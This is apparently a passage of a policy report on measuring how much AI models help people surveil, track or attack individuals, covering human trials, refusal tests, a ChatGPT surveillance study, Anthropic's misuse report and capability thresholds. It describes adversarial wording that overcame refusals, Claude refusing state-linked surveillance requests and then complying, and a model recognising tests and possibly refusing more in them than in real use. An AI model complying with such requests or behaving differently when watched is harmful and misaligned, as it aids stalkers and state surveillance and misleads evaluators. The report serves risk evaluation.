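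*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends testing new claims about AI at the 0.5 per cent significance level, because false alarms in a young field can set bad precedents. In the first example in the table, this would raise the required sample from 82 to 139 people per group. With 82, the chance of detecting the difference would drop from 80 to about 50 per cent. For an irreversible release, missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm, so a stricter test isn't automatically safer. Reporting the estimated difference with its confidence interval lets readers weigh both errors.

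Randomising teams instead of individuals takes more people. Members of a team share ideas and mistakes, so four people in one team provide less information than four people working separately. The usual correction multiplies the number of participants by:

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the team size and *ρ* measures how similar teammates' results are, from 0 (no more similar than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). With teams of four and *ρ* = 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5, so each group needs about 205 people instead of 82. If each team produces a single robot program, all four members have the same result and *ρ* is 1. Each group then needs 82 teams, or 328 people, whereas Project Fetch had one team per group.

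Giving each participant several tasks reduces the number of people needed, but the result may depend heavily on who they are. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, and those who worked with an AI agent did significantly better. All five also co-wrote the study, so they may have wanted the agent to succeed, and a trial of five specialists reveals little about how novices would perform.

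### What biology trials suggest about novices

A model that does well on expert benchmarks may not help a novice much. In Hong and colleagues' trial, language models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. Participants with access to the models asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Two-fifths of the participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

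People with some training may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Similarly, a student who has taken one programming course might benefit more from an agent than someone who has never written code. Testing only complete novices could miss the group with the largest uplift.

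Results from the DNA assembly task may understate how much novices would gain from AI in a video search. A beginner can't tell a good DNA sequence from a bad one, but an ex-partner searching footage can recognise the victim. An agent can also run its own code and fix many errors before the user sees them.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to someone who helped run it, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four leading models came out during the trial. The post proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker benchmark tests for models released in between. It says this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release. They can't do that once a model's weights are published, so an open model needs its trial before publication.

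### When the model does the task alone

Anthropic wrote after the first phase of Project Fetch that "uplift often precedes autonomy". Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work. This sequence took less than a year for connecting to a robot and writing its basic software. A trial that takes a year to organise could therefore measure a way of people and models working together that is already out of date.

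A model that can work alone can still provide uplift. If a novice can type a request and get a working program, the uplift is the model's success rate minus the rate at which novices succeed without it. This could be close to 100 percentage points for someone with no skill and close to zero for an expert, although the expert would still save time. Researchers can estimate the model's success rate with many automated runs, which cost far less than recruiting people, but they still need human participants to measure how often novices succeed without it.

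A trial in which people use the model can also underestimate the danger, because people can do worse with a model than the model does alone. On one molecular biology benchmark in *LLM Novice Uplift*, a model working alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to several models scored 25 per cent. Users' results could improve quickly without any new release once they learn to leave the work to the model. Novices with models sometimes did better than the models alone, as on a set of difficult short-answer questions where they scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent.

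The search trial should include runs in which the agent works alone on the same footage. If the agent does better than the participants who used it, the participants' success rate is likely to rise as people learn to delegate to it. If the agent does worse, researchers can look at what the participants contributed, such as dismissing false matches. Researchers should also measure how many searches one person can run at once, which the success rate of a single search doesn't show.

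## Reading refusal tests and company misuse reports

Human trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators often turn to existing evidence. AI companies and outside researchers test whether models refuse requests to help with surveillance, and some companies report misuse they have caught. Both kinds of evidence come from models that a company hosts on its own servers. This evidence can help evaluators decide what to test, but it does not measure uplift.

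### Willingness and usefulness

In a refusal test, evaluators send a model requests it should decline and count how often it declines. The count doesn't measure how useful the model's answers would be. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 requests for help with tracking people, and a search engine would have given an equally useful answer to 55 of those 60. The model's compliance rate is 60 per cent, but its answers are more useful than the search engine's in at most five cases. A model that answered only ten requests could help users more if they couldn't have found those ten answers elsewhere.

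Some cybersecurity tests show how much a model's willingness to do a task can differ from its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released with the model, reports results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. Sonnet 5 succeeded at 52.7 per cent of the tasks with its safeguards off and at none with the default safeguards on.

### Tracking and surveillance in a system card

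Anthropic substantially revised its tracking and surveillance tests for Sonnet 5, which it released in June 2026. Its policy experts describe a fictional user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user in a multi-turn conversation with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own marking scheme, so surveillance scores aren't comparable with scores for other areas, such as violent extremism.

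Anthropic charts the results by category and describes Sonnet 5 as broadly comparable to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are more capable and could probably help a skilled user most, but the chart has no scores for them because Anthropic had withdrawn both under a US export-control directive and left them out of the revised surveillance test.

In one of the surveillance conversations, Sonnet 5 drew up a scheme for profiling people but declined to use it to classify social media posts. Anthropic counts this as an improvement in where the model stops helping. The refusal would protect people less if the user could take the scheme to another model that would classify the posts.

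A broader test of single requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, Sonnet 5 gave harmless responses to 96.65 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 97.71 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. On Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions to each conversation, Sonnet 5 did better, with 99.20 per cent compared with 98.29 per cent. Which model did better therefore depended on instructions that Anthropic can change at any time and that aren't part of either model's weights.

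Sonnet 5 also seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found that this ability has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far, but a model that recognises a test could refuse more often in the test than it would for a real stalker.

### The ChatGPT study

For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, two researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada sent 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website in May 2026. They stayed logged out and opened a new session for each request, so they saw what any member of the public would see. Half the requests were in plain language, and half used wording meant to overcome refusals.

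ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 per cent) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73 per cent). The two sets described different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure how much the adversarial wording helped. When the researchers retried the 22 failed plain requests with an adversarial addition, 8 succeeded.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Share that got substantive help |
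|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling, locating or identifying individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private traits, such as health | 16 | 69% |
| Surveillance code | 17 | 65% |
| Automated surveillance with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

The requests about individuals are the most relevant to the threat from an abusive ex-partner. Many of the others concern a government, an employer or a whole city, and some describe ordinary engineering, such as running face recognition on many cameras at once. The researchers developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT, and they warn that the rates apply to this set of requests, not to the model in general. They couldn't tell which version of the model they were using because the website doesn't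 disclose it.

One person judged all the answers. Two AI models judged them separately and agreed with that person in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions, which makes relying on a single judge less of a concern. Automated scoring did worse on answers that combined a refusal with code. Two standard classifiers rated all four of these answers, including one from the retries, as harmless, but the human judge counted one as real help. In the other three, the code did something narrower or safer than the user had asked for.

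The researchers accept that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums. They argue that ChatGPT adds something by collecting it, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. That is plausible, especially for someone with little skill, but the study barely tests it. Each session contained a single request, so there were no follow-up questions. The plain requests asked for only one paragraph or a piece of code, and someone would need much more than a paragraph to build a city's camera network. The researchers leave a comparison with web search to future work, and nobody tried using the answers to find a consenting volunteer.

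### Anthropic's misuse report

Misuse reports are useful because they start from what real people tried to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including ten surveillance cases from roughly the first seven months of 2026. The actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos models except in one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission).

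| Actor, as Anthropic describes it | Main use of Claude | Refusals or limits that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial surveillance vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, group and politics | Still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling and trying to recruit Uyghurs in Syria | Claude declined several of the most severe requests |
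| A Chinese religious-affairs intelligence desk | Dossiers on religious leaders and members of the diaspora | None described |
| Chinese police and state security units | Reports on dissidents, including ten private citizens to "control" | Claude refused one request, then gave in |
| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media | None described |
| Two Iranian security units | Software for identifying and profiling people | Claude refused explicit profiling but not many of the software requests |
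| A consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Software to monitor the country's mobile networks | The ban did not stop the finished system |
| Three other Iran-linked actors | Profiling people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, designing a vehicle- and phone-tracking system, and building spyware | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from the spyware builder |

In the spyware case, Claude refused 90 per cent of the openly malicious requests, which would be a respectable score in a system card, but the actor still got enough help to build the spyware. A refusal rate doesn't measure whether the project as a whole succeeds, which is what affects a victim.

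Most of the ten cases involve text, phone records or software engineering, with little computer vision. The case closest to following one person on video is in the chapter on distillation. A user whom Anthropic links to the Chinese military uploaded footage of one person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user believed they were using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but according to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude.

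The report also covers six conventional-weapons cases, involving actors in China, Russia and Yemen. Four of the actors wrote software for weapons or targeting, and the other two gathered intelligence or bought goods. Anthropic says the developers already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. One small team in Russia, which Anthropic doesn't consider part of the state, was designing drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. Such drones would go beyond anything documented in the drone attacks by non-state actors, but Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on circuit boards, not in flight. The Yemeni group did test a guided rocket, apparently without success.

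### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and its chapter on cyberattacks divides this into speed, scale and depth. An example of speed is an intruder who went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The surveillance cases include examples of scale and depth. The consultant in Mali worked on a system covering about 25 million SIM cards, which shows scale. An operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit people in Syrian dialect, which shows depth.

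Speed, scale and depth are sensible outcomes for a human trial to measure, but these examples describe only what happened with AI. Nobody knows how long the intruder would have taken without Claude, or whether the consultant would have hired programmers instead. The closest to a comparison is the religious-affairs desk, which Anthropic says once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The report doesn't give the desk's earlier output, and other tools may have changed in the meantime.

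The commercial vendor was apparently offering a similar surveillance product before it had Claude's help, which suggests a high baseline in that case. Journalists described the product in 2023 from a leaked brochure, and Anthropic says the capabilities in the brochure closely match what the vendor was building with Claude. Claude may therefore have saved the vendor work without giving it a new ability. Anthropic takes much the same view of the cyberattacks, none of which depended on an entirely new technique, and argues that AI has reduced the labour they take.

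Anthropic doesn't always conclude that uplift was large. In one case, a researcher used two of Claude's weaker models to plan experiments on bird flu, and the company judged that the models' help was limited and mostly clerical. This is the informed opinion of people who read the conversations, but nobody attempted the same work without the models for comparison.

### What detected cases leave out

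Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The number of cases of each kind of misuse is therefore a poor guide to how common that kind is. Suppose a company catches half of all state surveillance operations but only 1 per cent of stalkers, and its users include 20 state operations and 100 stalkers. On average it would catch ten operations and one stalker, and it would have a 37 per cent chance of catching no stalkers. A report with ten state cases and no stalkers would then be unsurprising, even though stalkers outnumbered state operations by five to one.

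Companies probably do detect state users more often than abusive individuals. A government office that produces reports every day leaves a long record on the company's servers, whereas an abusive ex-partner may ask three questions that look like anybody else's. None of the ten surveillance cases involves an abusive partner, and Anthropic says that nearly all the operators were aligned with states. States also have the highest baseline. The cases show that security agencies find AI useful, but they provide little evidence about people with no budget and one victim in mind.

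The chapter on cyberattacks has a better case for that purpose. A French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, used Claude to build a search service from tens of millions of stolen records, then published it on the dark web so that people could look up members of a political movement by name. Anyone with a grudge against a member could then use the service without technical skill. As with a published program for finding people in video, the builder's uplift could be much smaller than the users' combined uplift.

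Anthropic has an interest in how readers see its report. It sells access to models with safeguards, competes with the Chinese companies that it accuses of distillation, and recommends identity checks and restricted access for the riskiest abilities. The American broadcaster WDBO notes that the company was planning a public share sale when it published the report, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety concerns two days earlier. Anthropic also admits failures in the report. In one Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the individual cases more believable, but they don't make the selection representative. Outsiders can check some of the cases, such as those that match earlier journalism, but not the conversations behind them.

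### Why neither source carries over to open weights

Refusal tests don't work on open detectors, trackers or re-identification models, because these models receive no requests that they could decline. A report that such a model "complied" every time would not show how well it finds people, since the same would be true of a model that finds nobody.

Open vision-language models and agents can refuse requests, so it makes sense to test refusals in the downloaded version. But the result applies only to that version, and users can alter the weights. They can also leave out instructions like those that made Sonnet 5 safer on Anthropic's website, and the external filters that a host may add. The CyberGym score with safeguards off is therefore a better analogy for a downloaded model. An evaluator should measure what the model can do when it complies, and treat its refusals as an inconvenience to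 casual users.

Misuse reports depend on a company being able to see what its users do, and a developer can't see this once people run its model on their own computers. An absence of reported misuse is therefore almost no evidence that an open model is harmless. A hosting company that runs an open model for its users could monitor them much as Anthropic does, but the people with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid hosting companies.

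Bans and refusals also move some users to other models. The system in Mali ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with design but left the system running. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. In one of the biology cases, a platform for researchers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. No banned user in these cases is known to have switched to open weights, though local models are an obvious fallback for anyone who already has them.

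Anthropic expects open models to make this problem worse. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that models distilled from Anthropic's are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, and that the risk multiplies if developers then release them openly. Anthropic competes with those developers, but its prediction doesn't depend on distillation, because users refused by one model could turn to any open model that is good enough. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the open models it had tested were behind the best closed ones but still capable of concerning work.

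A human trial could measure how much refusals protect people. Researchers could ask three groups to locate a volunteer, giving the first group a hosted agent with its normal safeguards, the second the same agent plus an open-weight one, and the third neither. If the second group located the volunteer much more often than the first, the hosted agent's refusals would be protecting people only from attackers who don't look for an alternative.

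## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Benchmarks, whole-task tests, human trials and misuse reports each cover part of the path from downloading a model to hurting someone. To judge the whole path, an evaluator can split it into stages, estimate the chance that an attacker completes each one with and without the model, and combine the estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach from industries such as nuclear power. They describe a specific kind of attack and estimate its risk without AI, then ask experts to judge from test results how much a model would change each part of the estimate.

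### Stages that must all succeed

If an attack fails whenever any one of its stages fails, its chance of success is:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Each *p* is the chance of passing a stage for someone who has already passed all the earlier ones. A test of following should therefore start where the finding stage ends, which may be a distant view of the person's back. If the test starts with a clear view from the front, the result will be too high.

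Sometimes an attacker needs only one of several methods to work. Suppose an ex-partner has a 60 per cent chance of learning where the victim is from mutual friends and a 10 per cent chance of finding out by searching footage. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9), or 64 per cent. If a model makes the footage search five times as likely to work, raising its chance to 50 per cent, the combined chance rises to 80 per cent, an increase of only a quarter.

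The number of stages is a compromise. Murray and colleagues note that narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But a long list leaves out routes that the people who wrote it didn't think of, and experts may picture a different attack at each stage, so the combined figure may not describe any possible attack.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. In the example, someone wants to use a drone to harm a particular person. "All remaining steps" covers everything besides flying the drone and finding and following the person, including not being stopped by the police.

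| Stage | Novice with existing tools | Novice with better perception | Skilled pilot with existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finding the person | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Following the person | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All remaining steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Better perception raises the novice's chance of success from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent, which makes success six times as likely but adds only 3 percentage points. The same software raises the skilled pilot's chance from 3.2 to 3.6 per cent, an increase of one-eighth, or 0.4 points. A real pilot would probably also operate the aircraft better, but keeping that stage at 0.5 isolates the effect of perception. The difference in uplift therefore comes entirely from the baseline. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations of open-weight models still don't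 systematically compare them with existing tools.

Better perception also can't raise the total above 5 per cent. Even if the software found and followed the person every time, the attacker would still have to operate the aircraft (0.5) and complete the remaining steps (0.1), and 0.5 × 0.1 is 0.05. Doubling the chance of completing the remaining steps would double the total, whatever the quality of the perception model.

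Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between studies that measure different things. The ratio is also easier to estimate here, because the sixfold rise depends only on finding and following, and an evaluator needs no figures for the other stages. The difference is the better guide to extra harm, but it requires a figure for every stage, including those that nobody can ethically test.

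### Stages that fail together

The formula requires conditional probabilities, but evaluators usually have separate scores for finding a person and following them. Multiplying these scores assumes the two stages are independent, even though poor light can cause both to fail and a skilled attacker will tend to be better at both.

In the example, suppose that whenever conditions allow a novice to find someone, they also allow the novice to follow that person. The chance of doing both is then 0.3, the lower of the two separate figures, instead of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. With better perception it is 0.8 instead of 0.72. The overall chance therefore rises from 1.5 to 4 per cent. Ignoring the correlation would more than double the apparent relative uplift, from a factor of about 2.7 to 6, but would increase the absolute difference only from 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

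Murray and colleagues suggest representing the shared cause directly, for example by estimating each stage separately for skilled and unskilled attackers. Their cyberattack models leave out most such links for simplicity. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also multiply the stages of an attack and acknowledge that this ignores correlation between the stages.

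Better perception matters more when the novice can make repeated attempts. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts give the novice a 6 per cent chance of at least one success with existing tools and a 31 per cent chance with better perception. The difference is 25 percentage points, compared with 3 for a single attempt, although the ratio between the two chances is slightly lower.

But some obstacles don't vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the 0.1 for the remaining steps means that one attacker in ten can always complete them and the other nine never can. Within ten attempts, 4.6 per cent of attackers then succeed with existing tools and 9.9 per cent with better perception. The gain is about 5 percentage points instead of 25, and no number of attempts can take the total above 10 per cent. Arrests after failed attempts would lower the total further. Evaluators should ask why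 each stage fails before assuming that more attempts will overcome the failure.

### From success to expected harm

The chance that one attempt succeeds is only part of the harm a model might cause. The expected change in harm over a year is:

*ΔH = (N₁ × A₁ × P₁ × S₁) − (N₀ × A₀ × P₀ × S₀)*

*N* is the number of people who try, *A* the average number of attempts each makes, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *S* the severity of a success. Figures marked 1 are with the model, and those marked 0 are without it. Evaluators should calculate this separately for each type of attacker and add up the results. They also need a unit for severity. SaferAI, where Murray works, measures the harm from cyberattacks in dollars, but money is a poor measure of stalking or killing. Counting the victims of each kind of harm separately is clearer.

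A model can increase harm while lowering the average success rate. Suppose 100 skilled pilots each make one attempt a year, with the 3.2 per cent chance of success in the table. On average, about 3.2 succeed. A new model raises their chance to 3.6 per cent and also attracts 400 novices, each with a 1 per cent chance. The expected number of successes rises to 7.6, but the average success rate falls to 1.5 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the model had made attackers less effective, although the expected number of victims had more than doubled.

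Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish a higher chance of success (efficacy uplift), more attacks (volume uplift), and the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims (target uplift). In their nine cyberattack scenarios, no single factor consistently explained the increase in harm. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that success rates capture most of the effect.

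Several effects of better perception would appear mainly in *N* and *A*:

- People who could not previously fly or search footage might try, which raises *N*.
- Software can look for many people at once. Anthropic warns that AI help with identifying people could expose a larger group to scrutiny. If the evaluator counts each person sought as one attempt, a search for 50 people raises *A* fiftyfold compared with a search for one.
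- An attacker who can stay further from the scene may be harder to identify and so freer to try again. This raises *A*.
- A lower risk of being caught may also persuade people who were previously afraid to try, which raises *N* again.

If avoiding arrest is one of the remaining steps, a lower risk of arrest also raises *P*. The evaluator has to decide which arrests belong in each term, or the same benefit will count twice.

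The number of people who try also depends on their chance of success. Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of success after three months' work is more likely to start than someone who expects a 1 per cent chance after a year. He therefore assumes that people with more relevant training are also more likely to try. For perception models, attackers' beliefs about the time required and the chance of success may matter more than the true figures. A convincing online video of a drone following somebody could attract people who would fail with the software.

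Anterola and colleagues account for open release with a multiplier on harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a company's servers, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights, because users can copy and alter the model. They chose these values themselves and acknowledge that this part of their model has the least evidence. A multiplier is also a poor fit for a plain detector, which has few safeguards to lose. It is better to estimate how many more people would use the detector because it is free to download, and include that figure in *N*.

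### Ranges and expert judgement

Tests can supply some of these numbers. For instance, Anthropic's drone evaluation provides evidence about flying, finding and following, but not about the remaining steps or how many people would try. Evaluators have to use judgement for the rest, and the published methods are meant to make that judgement explicit.

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then revise their answers alone, and the organisers combine the revised answers. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An evaluator of perception models might ask the experts, "If a novice has software that finds a volunteer in 90 per cent of staged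 searches, in what share of real searches would the novice find the person they want?"

For the cyberattack study, researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, twice. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. According to a comment on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, some experts also objected that a benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. The same objection would apply to using accuracy on Market-1501 to estimate the chance of finding one person in a city.

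Because experts are scarce, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and estimate the values for the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that humans also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Simulated experts are therefore a reasonable check on stage probabilities but a poor source for the number of attackers.

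Asking a reviewer to check the figures takes little effort, and researchers can test whether the reviewer is paying attention by altering some of them. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the supporting reasons. The expert disputed all three.

Suppose the plausible ranges for the novice with existing tools are 0.3 to 0.7 for flying, 0.1 to 0.5 for finding, 0.2 to 0.6 for following and 0.02 to 0.3 for the remaining steps. Multiplying the low values gives 0.012 per cent, and multiplying the high values gives 6.3 per cent. This range is too wide unless every estimate is wrong in the same direction. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each stage from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same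 expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together.

The results can still be very uncertain. Righetti used a staged model to estimate the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, and got 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the estimate rose to about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

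Righetti's two ranges overlap, but the thresholds could still make a difference, because much of the uncertainty affects both figures equally. If he has overestimated the number of people who would ever try by a factor of ten, both figures are ten times too high and the ratio between them is unchanged. Evaluators should therefore calculate the change within each simulated draw and report a range for that change, as well as ranges for the risk with and without the model.

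Anyone making an estimate should also state what defences they assume. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various harms would be over five years under two scenarios. One scenario assumed that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. An estimate for perception models could similarly have one version that assumes today's access to camera footage and another that assumes tighter controls.

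### Naming what would change the estimate

An estimate is more useful if forecasters say in advance what evidence would change it, and by how much. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent assuming language models gained several abilities that anyone can later check for, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

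Large changes in a test result may justify only small changes in the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which novices with language models succeeded five times as often as those without them. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. After the actual trial found no significant benefit, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent among the 65 forecasters who answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

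In the drone example, some observations would change the estimate far more than others. If a trial showed that novices with the new software found the person only 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, the estimated gain would fall from 3 points to 1.4. If a trial showed that hobby pilots already succeeded 80 per cent of the time at both finding and following the person, the gain for attackers with those skills would be 0.4 points. Testing the hobby pilots would be cheap and require no AI, so it should probably come first.

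The chance of success at the remaining steps is the most uncertain part of the estimate. If it could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3, the novice's gain could range from 0.6 to 9 percentage points, and a better test of perception would not narrow that range. Evaluators can't run an experiment on those steps, but they can state what evidence they would look for in police and court records. If failed attackers had usually managed everything except finding or following the victim, the example's estimate of 0.1 would be too low, and better perception would be more dangerous than the example suggests.

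## Where capability thresholds work and where they fail

A developer or government with an estimate of extra harm still has to decide what to do about it. Several AI companies try to decide in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger safeguards or restrictions. Thresholds work well for dangers that come from a few very capable models. They work poorly for open perception models, which are small, numerous and already on people's computers. Thresholds could still work for the AI agents that connect such models.

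### How a threshold works

A company starts with a way a model could cause severe harm, works out what abilities the model would need, and picks tests for them. OpenAI runs automated tests before it deploys any model that might reach a threshold, and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials, before it advises the company's leaders. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, and says it will halt development until it has decided what they should be.

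Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert level below each main threshold, so that a model is less likely to pass the threshold unnoticed between rounds of tests. This would be useful for drone software, where a model can suddenly succeed at the whole task once it gains the last missing skill.

Companies often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was finding it harder to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on its new model's sabotage risk even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.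 A threshold can therefore prompt a company to act before the evidence is clear, but the decision depends on the people who interpret the tests.

These policies began as voluntary promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

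### Which harms the companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the worst risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties and sets a lower threshold. Google's policy, which covers its DeepMind laboratory, has thresholds for "severe" harm and, in some areas, a lower tier for "significant" harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number of deaths and uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense.

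| Framework | What it tracks | How severe the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
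| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misaligned AI | "Severe", or "significant" in the lower tier |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Catastrophes such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems |

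None of the four has a threshold for locating, following or attacking one person, and such an attack falls far below every numerical threshold. Google added its lower tier to catch less extreme risks sooner, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, but so far the tier covers only weapons of mass destruction and AI that might undermine human control. A member of the research organisation GovAI also complains, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

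One clause in OpenAI's governance framework mentions murder and assault. It applies when a model, acting autonomously, does something that would be a crime if a human did it, so it doesn't cover a person who uses a model to find and kill somebody.

Severity is the main reason for the exclusion. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the path to harm is plausible, the ability is measurable, the harm is severe, the outcome is new, and its effects are immediate or irreversible. An attack on an individual could meet every condition except severity. Attackers have already used drones against specific people, and Andon Labs has measured some of the skills involved. A death is irreversible, and the outcome would be new for an attacker who couldn't previously achieve it.

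The companies have a reasonable case for setting thresholds high. OpenAI wants to give the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safeguards cover lesser harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading effort thinly. The report gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. By this test, drone attacks on named people would rank low today.

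But limiting lesser harms depends on usage policies, refusals and monitoring. Reserving capability thresholds for severe harms therefore works for a hosted chatbot, but leaves a gap in protection against lesser harms when a model's weights are open.

A threshold based on single incidents also misses small harms that add up. Anthropic's method of ranking threats could in principle include them because it uses expected damage. EU law could also cover them, since it defines systemic risk partly by serious effects on public safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A model that led to widespread stalking might therefore pose a systemic risk even if no single case were a catastrophe.

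### Compute limits and small models

Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, so lawmakers use training compute as a first filter. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

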